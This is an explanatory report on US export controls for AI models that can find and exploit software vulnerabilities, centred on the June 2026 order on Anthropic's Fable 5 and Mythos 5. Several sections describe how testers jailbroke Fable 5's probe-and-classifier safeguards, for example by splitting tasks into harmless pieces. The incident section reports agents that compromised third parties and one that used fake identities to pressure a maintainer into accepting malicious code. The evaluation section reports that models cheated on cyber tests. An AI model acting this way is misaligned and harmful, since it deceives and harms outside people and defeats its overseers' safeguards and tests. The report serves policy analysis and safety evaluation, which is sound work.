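# Export controls on AI models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities

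## What is an export control, and what could it control in an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

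An export control is a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. The United States extended such rules from arms to commercial goods during the Second World War. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the present system as three regimes. The State Department licenses weapons. The Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries, companies and people. The Commerce Department covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or law-enforcement uses. A 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), gives the Commerce Department this power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences and administers the detailed rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

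### How the EAR work

The EAR cover items located in the United States and US-made items anywhere in the world, apart from exclusions set out in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, such as published information and software. An item that is "subject to the EAR" can usually be exported without a licence. Whether the exporter needs one depends mainly on four facts listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it.

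To answer the first question, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, BIS's public catalogue of sensitive items. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for instance, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks a chart that lists countries against reasons for control. An X where the destination country and one of the item's reasons meet means the export needs a licence, unless one of the written exceptions applies. An item without its own entry falls into a residual class, EAR99, and the chart does not apply to it.

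Restrictions based on the recipient and the use apply in addition to the list, and they cover EAR99 items too. One section of the EAR, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, forbids anyone to knowingly send any item subject to the EAR, even an office printer, to Chinese or Russian military intelligence without a licence. BIS reviews licence applications under that section with a presumption of denial.

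### Lists and letters

BIS can require a licence for a new kind of item by adding it to the control list. The entry is public and binds every exporter. If BIS has not yet settled on a permanent entry, it can use a temporary class, the 0Y521 series. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), suggests using that class to set the same technical threshold for all AI developers.

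The other route is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a single company or university that it needs a licence for the exports the letter describes. According to BIS's (2024) guidance for industry, each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge licence applications and how to file them. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. A letter binds only its recipient, so a rival may carry on selling a near-identical product. The rival may also never see the letter's wording. The June order was an is-informed letter, and its text became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later.

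A letter can cover items that are not on any list. In 2022, BIS sent such letters to chip companies before it published its 7 October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer cited in that article objected that the items in such letters are not on the control list and do not get equal treatment. BIS used letters again in May 2025, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) named sellers of chip-design software among the companies affected.

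The June order cited two legal grounds for requiring a licence by letter. The first is the military-intelligence section of the EAR, which lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that its item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The second is a provision of ECRA that requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

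Such an order appeals to the government because it is quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government can lift an order just as quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the June order in a post on X, which Fox Business quotes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

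### Exports that never leave the country

Most exports cross a border, but a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's country. The statutory definition of "export," in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, also includes such a release. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and certain protected people such as refugees.

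For example, an engineer with Indian citizenship might work in San Francisco on a visa, for a company that designs advanced chips. Her manager wants to show her the design files for a chip on the control list. Showing her the files on a screen or explaining them at a whiteboard is a release, which the law treats as an export of the design to India. So before the meeting, the company must check whether it would need a licence to send the same files to Bangalore. If it would, it must apply for one, even though the files will stay in California.

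Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application covers one person. The company sends copies of her passport, visa and work permit, along with a résumé that explains any gaps, a description of what she will do with the technology, and a plan for keeping it from other staff who have no licence. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions, which normally include a yearly report on her immigration and job status. If she got a green card, the company would no longer need a licence for her. If she had become a Canadian citizen after leaving India, the company would check the requirements for Canada instead, because BIS generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as it explains in *Deemed exports*.

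The June order used the terms of this system but dropped its country-by-country test. It required a licence before any release of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter reprinted in News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Release to a Canadian required a licence just as release to a Russian did, and so did release to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

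The ordinary deemed-export rule has a limit that matters a great deal for AI. It covers source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. If the company gives the Indian engineer a finished program to use at her desk, it has not made a deemed export.

### A flaw in a hospital program

Suppose a hospital uses a program to receive scanned letters from other clinics. The program sets aside enough memory for a file name of 100 characters and never checks how long the name is. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the next instruction it will run.

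The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. While the program's maker does not know about it, it is also called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. Here it might be a short script that sends the hospital a file with an overlong name, which makes the program run the attacker's commands. Writing a working script is a separate job from finding the missing check, and it can be much harder because modern computers have defences against this kind of attack. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a corrected version, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the exploit still works against every hospital that has not installed the correction.

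The maker's engineers need the first of those jobs done as much as any attacker does, since they cannot add the check until somebody notices that it is missing. This makes it difficult for an AI developer to help the engineers while turning the attackers away. One common tool is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It might allow a question about why the program crashes on long file names but block a request for a script to take over the hospital's server. It will sometimes block harmless requests and allow dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged in its response to the June order, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that many users found the safeguards on Fable 5 too broad.

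A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. For example, an attacker might split the hospital script into several harmless-looking programming exercises and assemble the answers afterwards. A jailbreak is narrow if it works for this script and little else, and universal if it unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, that narrow ones exist for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

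### What a foreign user gets from each part of a model

A government could try to keep the hospital exploit out of foreign hands by controlling the model's weights, its source code and the know-how behind it, access to the hosted model, or the model's individual outputs.

The weights are the learned numbers in a trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and the architecture, the plan by which those numbers work together, as "the entire, functioning model". Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that they can also modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competing system. The developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. Copying the weights does not copy a classifier that runs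 as a separate system on the developer's servers, and further training can erode the model's tendency to refuse requests. A foreign user with the weights could therefore keep asking for the hospital script until it worked. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

The developer's staff work with source code (the programs that train and run the model) and know-how (the knowledge of which methods succeed). The EAR calls the know-how "technology", roughly the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A foreign engineer who took the code and know-how home would not have a working model. Making one would take chips, data and a lot of money, though the same knowledge would also be useful for the next model. This part of an AI company most resembles the chip designer in San Francisco, and the company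 can manage it with the same kind of internal plan for separating staff. This affects many people, since foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the US workforce in the key technical fields, according to Just Security.

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back but, according to Harvard Law Review, never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The provider can keep records, run a classifier and close the account, so a foreign user gets the hospital script only if the request gets past those defences. Some of the model's abilities can still be copied through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this to Claude. Lawyers disagree over whether hosted access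 is an export.

An output is a single answer from the model. A control on outputs would apply only when an answer contained controlled information, whether a person or a model wrote it, so a French accountant could still use the model for spreadsheets. The Law Reform Institute, whose results appear in the Just Security article, asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably fall under the State Department's arms rules in at least one category of weapon. The testers built nothing from the answers, so they did not establish that the information was correct.

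Enforcing a control on outputs would be difficult. Deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the reader's nationality and location, which an online user can fake. Just Security argues that the company running the model would still be the exporter, and that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse it, because civil liability under these rules does not depend on intent.

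The June order named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention individual outputs. Mayer Brown reads it as treating remote access to the models as a release. The firm says the Commerce Department had never before controlled a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code.

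## How well can frontier models find and exploit software flaws?

When the Commerce Department issued the June order, the strongest AI models could find serious flaws in heavily tested software and often turn a known flaw into a working exploit. They had also taken over small simulated company networks in British government tests, although nobody was defending those networks. OpenAI has since released a model that scores higher on exploit tests than the two models in the order.

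### Why coding skill becomes attacking skill

The hospital program described earlier never checks the length of a file name. The engineer who maintains it and the attacker who wants to break into it start with the same work. They read the code to see how data moves through it, and they look for assumptions that a stranger could make false, such as that file names are short. They test their guess by giving the program a very long name. A crash confirms the guess, and otherwise they go back to the code and try another.

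Programmers do this every day when they debug their own work, so a model that learns to write and debug code learns it too. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Many serious flaws, like the one in the hospital program, involve memory, and standard tools detect memory errors automatically, so the model can use them to check its guesses. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in this way, and all of them were real.

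The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how long a security task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. METR, a research non-profit, measures ordinary programming tasks in a similar way, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar rates are consistent with attacking skill growing out of coding skill, though most abilities of AI models improved over the same period.

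Once the crash confirms the flaw, the engineer adds a length check, makes sure the program still opens real letters, and releases the new version. The attacker instead has to turn the crash into control over what the program does next, which often means combining several flaws.

Defensive and offensive work overlap even here. Engineers can't fix everything at once, and a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is urgent. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the mistake was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

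### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave selected defenders access. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic moved the members into one of three access tiers in a wider programme for security professionals.

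Anthropic's researchers had first run their own search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and either reported finding nothing or wrote up a flaw with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and important. The researchers looked for flaws nobody knew about, because a model could reproduce a published one from its training data.

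One discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the internet, and it depended on two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in code that normally could not run. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought that flaw would be hard to exploit.

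Professional security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But outsiders could check very little at the time, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by April and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest for safety.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later outside review by the AI research group Epoch AI, counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw.

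It is harder to say whether the model or the money produced the surge. Glasswing paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

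Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws is unclear, while the gain in exploiting them is large. It does say that the model raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which matters because people must check each report before anyone acts on it.

### One model released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to vetted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale. Some law-firm notes on the June order confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and date it to April.

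Fable 5's cyber safeguards use a probe to monitor the model's internal activity on all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The safeguards block work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as searching for vulnerabilities. On one exploit test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does, and published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

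That conclusion holds only as long as the safeguards work. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could break a task into smaller pieces and start again when blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short attack tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards. In a few hours, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found another way past the safeguards, and their report led to the June order.

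A control on Mythos 5 alone would have left a model with identical weights on public sale, with only safeguards to keep users from accessing its full abilities.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

The clearest improvement was in exploiting Firefox. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to exploit flaws in the part of the browser that runs web page scripts. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

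Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, until then its most capable generally available model. The scores below come from Anthropic's system card, and the Mythos 5 tests ran without safeguards.

| Test | What the model had to do | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 known flaws) | Trigger a flaw from a general description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
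| OSS-Fuzz (about 830 targets) | Find a flaw in up-to-date software and cause a crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz (same targets) | Find a flaw and use it to alter the program's memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws) | Reach 16 stages on the way to full control | 5.56 on average | 9.90 on average | 10.75 on average |
| Firefox (250 attempts) | Build a full working exploit from known crashes | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

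Opus 4.8 comes close to the Mythos models at triggering flaws but falls far behind at exploiting them. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so even a perfect score would not mean the model could take over a Firefox user's machine.

ExploitBench has more of the real protections turned on. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and a program checks which of 16 stages its exploit reaches. At the last stage, the exploit can run any code the attacker chooses inside the engine.

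*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached that stage for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it on the standard set-up, though one model did so twice with its own special tools. In one of its exploits, Mythos Preview used an approach that Lee had once discussed with a human expert who had written an exploit for the same flaw, and that both had dismissed as too complex.

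A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other open-source software. University researchers in the United States and Germany built it, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret. Some security protections are turned off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks through the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow such an attack.

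In both benchmarks, the model starts with a flaw that somebody else has found. A real attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw has to find one and then exploit it, and OSS-Fuzz is closer to that task. Mythos 5 found some flaw in most of its targets but gained control of which instruction the program runs next in only 13 of about 830. Mythos Preview did so in 12 and Opus 4.8 in none. A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker, however, because a single good exploit for a popular program can be used against many victims.

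### Results from OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

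Astra might have seen the answers behind that score in its training data, so OpenAI also built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. In separate assessments led by experts, it built an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. All these results were obtained with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, and ordinary users get a more restricted version.

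Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Mythos Preview had 157 successes, or about 17%, but the two companies may not have used the same time limits and protections.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. Models in that tier give real technical help with known methods of attack but still need people to carry out a large operation. OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels differently, so the ratings can't be used to rank the two models. Anthropic reports that its later model, Mythos 5.1, does at least as well as Mythos 5 on internal cyber tests. Security professionals could apply to use Mythos 5.1 by October.

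The public evidence on Google's models is thinner and older. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must complete an attack from start to finish. Epoch AI reports that score, citing Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs on the same test, and Opus 4.8 16.6%. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but not its critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

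AISI found in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model available to the public.

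### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder who has exploited one program still has to find a way from that machine to the data or equipment that matters. AISI uses simulated networks to test whether models can do this. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

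Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later did about as well, with a similar average and 3 complete takeovers in 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Some commentators took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, but AISI had tested an early version. A newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

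Mythos 5 matched the newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but did not solve Cooling Tower. AISI also tested it on a third network, Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. The best attempts stopped at step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model.

These networks are easier to attack than those of most large companies. They are small and contain planted weaknesses, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. The software records suspicious activity but nobody responds to it, so the model can continue even if its attack is easy to detect. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos 5 can attack small, poorly protected company networks once it is inside.

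Other features of the tests cause the results to understate models' ability. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit. AISI also has a separate set of shorter tasks, six of which it expects to take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so that set can no longer measure how much more the model can do. Cheating also complicates the results, because a model that reaches the goal in a way the testers did not intend may not have the skill they meant to measure. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

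Accidents in 2026 gave some evidence from live systems. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. In 10 of 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent, running on Mythos 5, used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers. A member of the public using Fable 5 would not have had those conditions.

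## How were hacking tools and model weights controlled before 2026?

BIS had written one rule for hacking tools and another for model weights before it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It dropped its first draft of the hacking-tool rule after security researchers objected, and the version in force since 2022 does not restrict most defensive work. BIS never enforced the rule on model weights. Neither rule stopped foreigners from using a model over the internet.

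### Spyware and the 2013 entry

In the early 2010s, researchers found Western-made spyware being used against dissidents in the Middle East, as PoweredByAI's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* (2026) recounts. Governments responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Every member must accept a new entry, and each then writes it into its own rules. In December 2013, the members added controls on "intrusion software".

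Under the definition, which the EAR also use, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The script that takes over the hospital's server diverts a program, so it would be intrusion software if it also defeated the server's protections. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to study how software behaves.

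The 2013 controls covered the equipment and software used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. This suited the spyware trade, where a company might sell a police force a whole system for infecting phones and collecting their contents, but it also affected many people who had nothing to do with spyware.

### Why security researchers opposed the 2015 proposal

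BIS published its plan to add the controls to the EAR in the Federal Register notice *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only other exception was for exports to or for the US government. BIS said the controls would cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. BIS planned to deny licences by default for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities, and it could ask applicants for their source code.

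Suppose a researcher in Texas finds the missing length check in the hospital program, and the program's maker is in Germany. To convince the maker that the flaw is urgent, she explains how an attacker could get past the computer's protections. Under the proposal, she would probably have needed a licence to send that explanation. She might have needed another to discuss it with an Indian colleague in her office, since that would be a deemed export. But she could have posted the same explanation on a public website without a licence, because the EAR exclude published information. The proposal would therefore have made it easier to publish an unfixed flaw, where attackers could read about it, than to report it to the company that could fix it.

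BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its later Federal Register notice, *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries were too broad and described the technology wrongly, that the rule would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple legitimate research. Members of Congress also raised concerns. BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 and 2017 the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

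### The exemptions and the 2021 rule

The members published the new text in December 2017. It used the narrower term "command and control" in place of the wording about software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and it excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

The change that mattered most to researchers was that the control no longer applied to know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Roughly, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means giving the people responsible for dealing with an attack the information they need. The researcher in Texas could now send her explanation to Germany without a licence. The exemption would not apply if she sold it to a broker who collects zero-days for spyware companies.

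The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on cybersecurity items to the Export Administration Regulations in October 2021. The controls took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, and BIS finalised them that May.

The 2021 rule also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which covers the tools as well as the know-how. With ACE, an exporter can send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. It has several limits:

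- ACE does not cover exports to Iran, North Korea or Cuba.
- Government customers in a long list of countries, including China and Russia, are generally excluded. The list also includes Israel and Taiwan, but their national incident-response teams can still receive tools for dealing with attacks and disclosing flaws.
- Private customers in China, Russia and other countries of concern are excluded unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or the customer belongs to a favoured group such as banks and hospitals.
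- An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

The limit on private customers does not apply to deemed exports. An American security company can therefore show a controlled tool to a Chinese engineer on its staff without a licence, as long as she isn't acting for a government and the company has no reason to expect misuse.

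BIS expected the rule to have little effect on industry. The law firm DLA Piper was less sure, calling ACE "highly fact-specific" in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) and expecting it to help with only a narrow set of exports. To use ACE, an exporter has to find out who the customer is, whether it counts as part of a government and what it will do with the tool. The exemption for disclosing a flaw is simpler to use, because it removes the know-how from control, whoever receives it.

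The controls have done less to limit spyware, the problem that prompted them. Israel, home to some of the most active spyware makers, is not a Wassenaar member, and Italy for a time licensed the spyware company Hacking Team to export worldwide. But the German company FinFisher shut down in 2022, after prosecutors investigated it for allegedly selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

### Would a model that writes exploits count?

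A general AI model is not intrusion software, because it doesn't hide from antivirus programs or run on the victim's computer. The closest match is the entry for software "specially designed" to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. Mythos 5 can generate exploits, but it is hard to show that Anthropic specially designed it to do so.

Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training. Under the EAR, an item is "specially designed" if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, but the definition excludes software developed for general use. Fable 5 went on general sale, and most buyers wanted help with ordinary work, so it looks like general-purpose software.

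The government would have a better argument about Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to security partners. But BIS would have to explain how the same model weights could be specially designed for exploits in one product and not in the other. It would have an easier case against a developer that trained a model specifically to write exploits, or a company selling a program used only to direct a general model to write them.

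A single answer from a model might also count as know-how for developing intrusion software, but the exemption for vulnerability disclosure would cover many such answers.

Even if BIS had placed Fable 5 under the hacking-tool entry, ACE would probably have allowed most foreign customers to keep using it, so this rule was of little use to a government that wanted to shut out all foreigners.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

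In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first export control on AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS was worried about uses of advanced models that included weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and "powerful offensive cyber operations".

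An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip from 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so it affected no existing model.

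The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The third contained China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, and the second contained all remaining countries.

A middle-tier country such as India had a quota for chips, but BIS restricted exports of weights to it almost as tightly as exports to China, because it would presume denial of a licence to export them to any company headquartered outside the first tier. A first-tier company could receive the weights without a licence, and could also keep them in a middle-tier country if the building met strict security requirements. These included windowless server rooms, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Nobody could use this exception to keep weights in China.

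Two provisions in the rule contrast sharply with the June order. Companies headquartered in the first tier did not need licences for permanent regular employees of other nationalities, so a Chinese engineer at an American AI company could have kept working with the weights. The rule's guidelines for approved data-centre operators also stated that giving customers access to models over the internet was "not prohibited", and that this would change only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computers at home.

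### Open weights

The control did not cover open-weight models, which count as published. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also excluded models built from open weights, unless the developer added a large amount of further training (at minimum, 2.5 × 10^25 operations).

Open-weight models could also raise the threshold for closed ones. If someone published an open-weight model as capable as a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled. BIS would compare models by their combined results on widely used benchmarks, and a developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was exempt.

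*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the control largely symbolic. They did let a foreign government use any model that its developer had published. But guarding the weights of a closed model would have achieved little when anyone could download a better one. The exemptions also made little difference at first, because King & Spalding was aware of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations when it published *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

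### Why BIS counted operations

BIS considered training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, "a reasonable proxy" for how well it performs. A rule based on compute is also easy to administer. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so knows whether it will need a licence, whereas it can test hacking skill only once the model exists. BIS could also use this one number for all the dangers on its list, instead of separate tests for weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks.

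Compute doesn't measure any of those dangers directly. In a comment on the rule, Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected that more computation does not necessarily produce harmful abilities. Two developers might each use 2 × 10^26 operations, one to train a model that writes code and the other to train a model that makes videos. The rule would have treated both models' weights alike, although only the first model might be able to exploit the hospital program.

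A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and training methods improve. If the exploit-writing skill of Mythos 5 took more than 10^26 operations in 2026, a later developer might reach it with fewer and escape the control. The adjustment for open-weight models made this worse because it could only raise the threshold.

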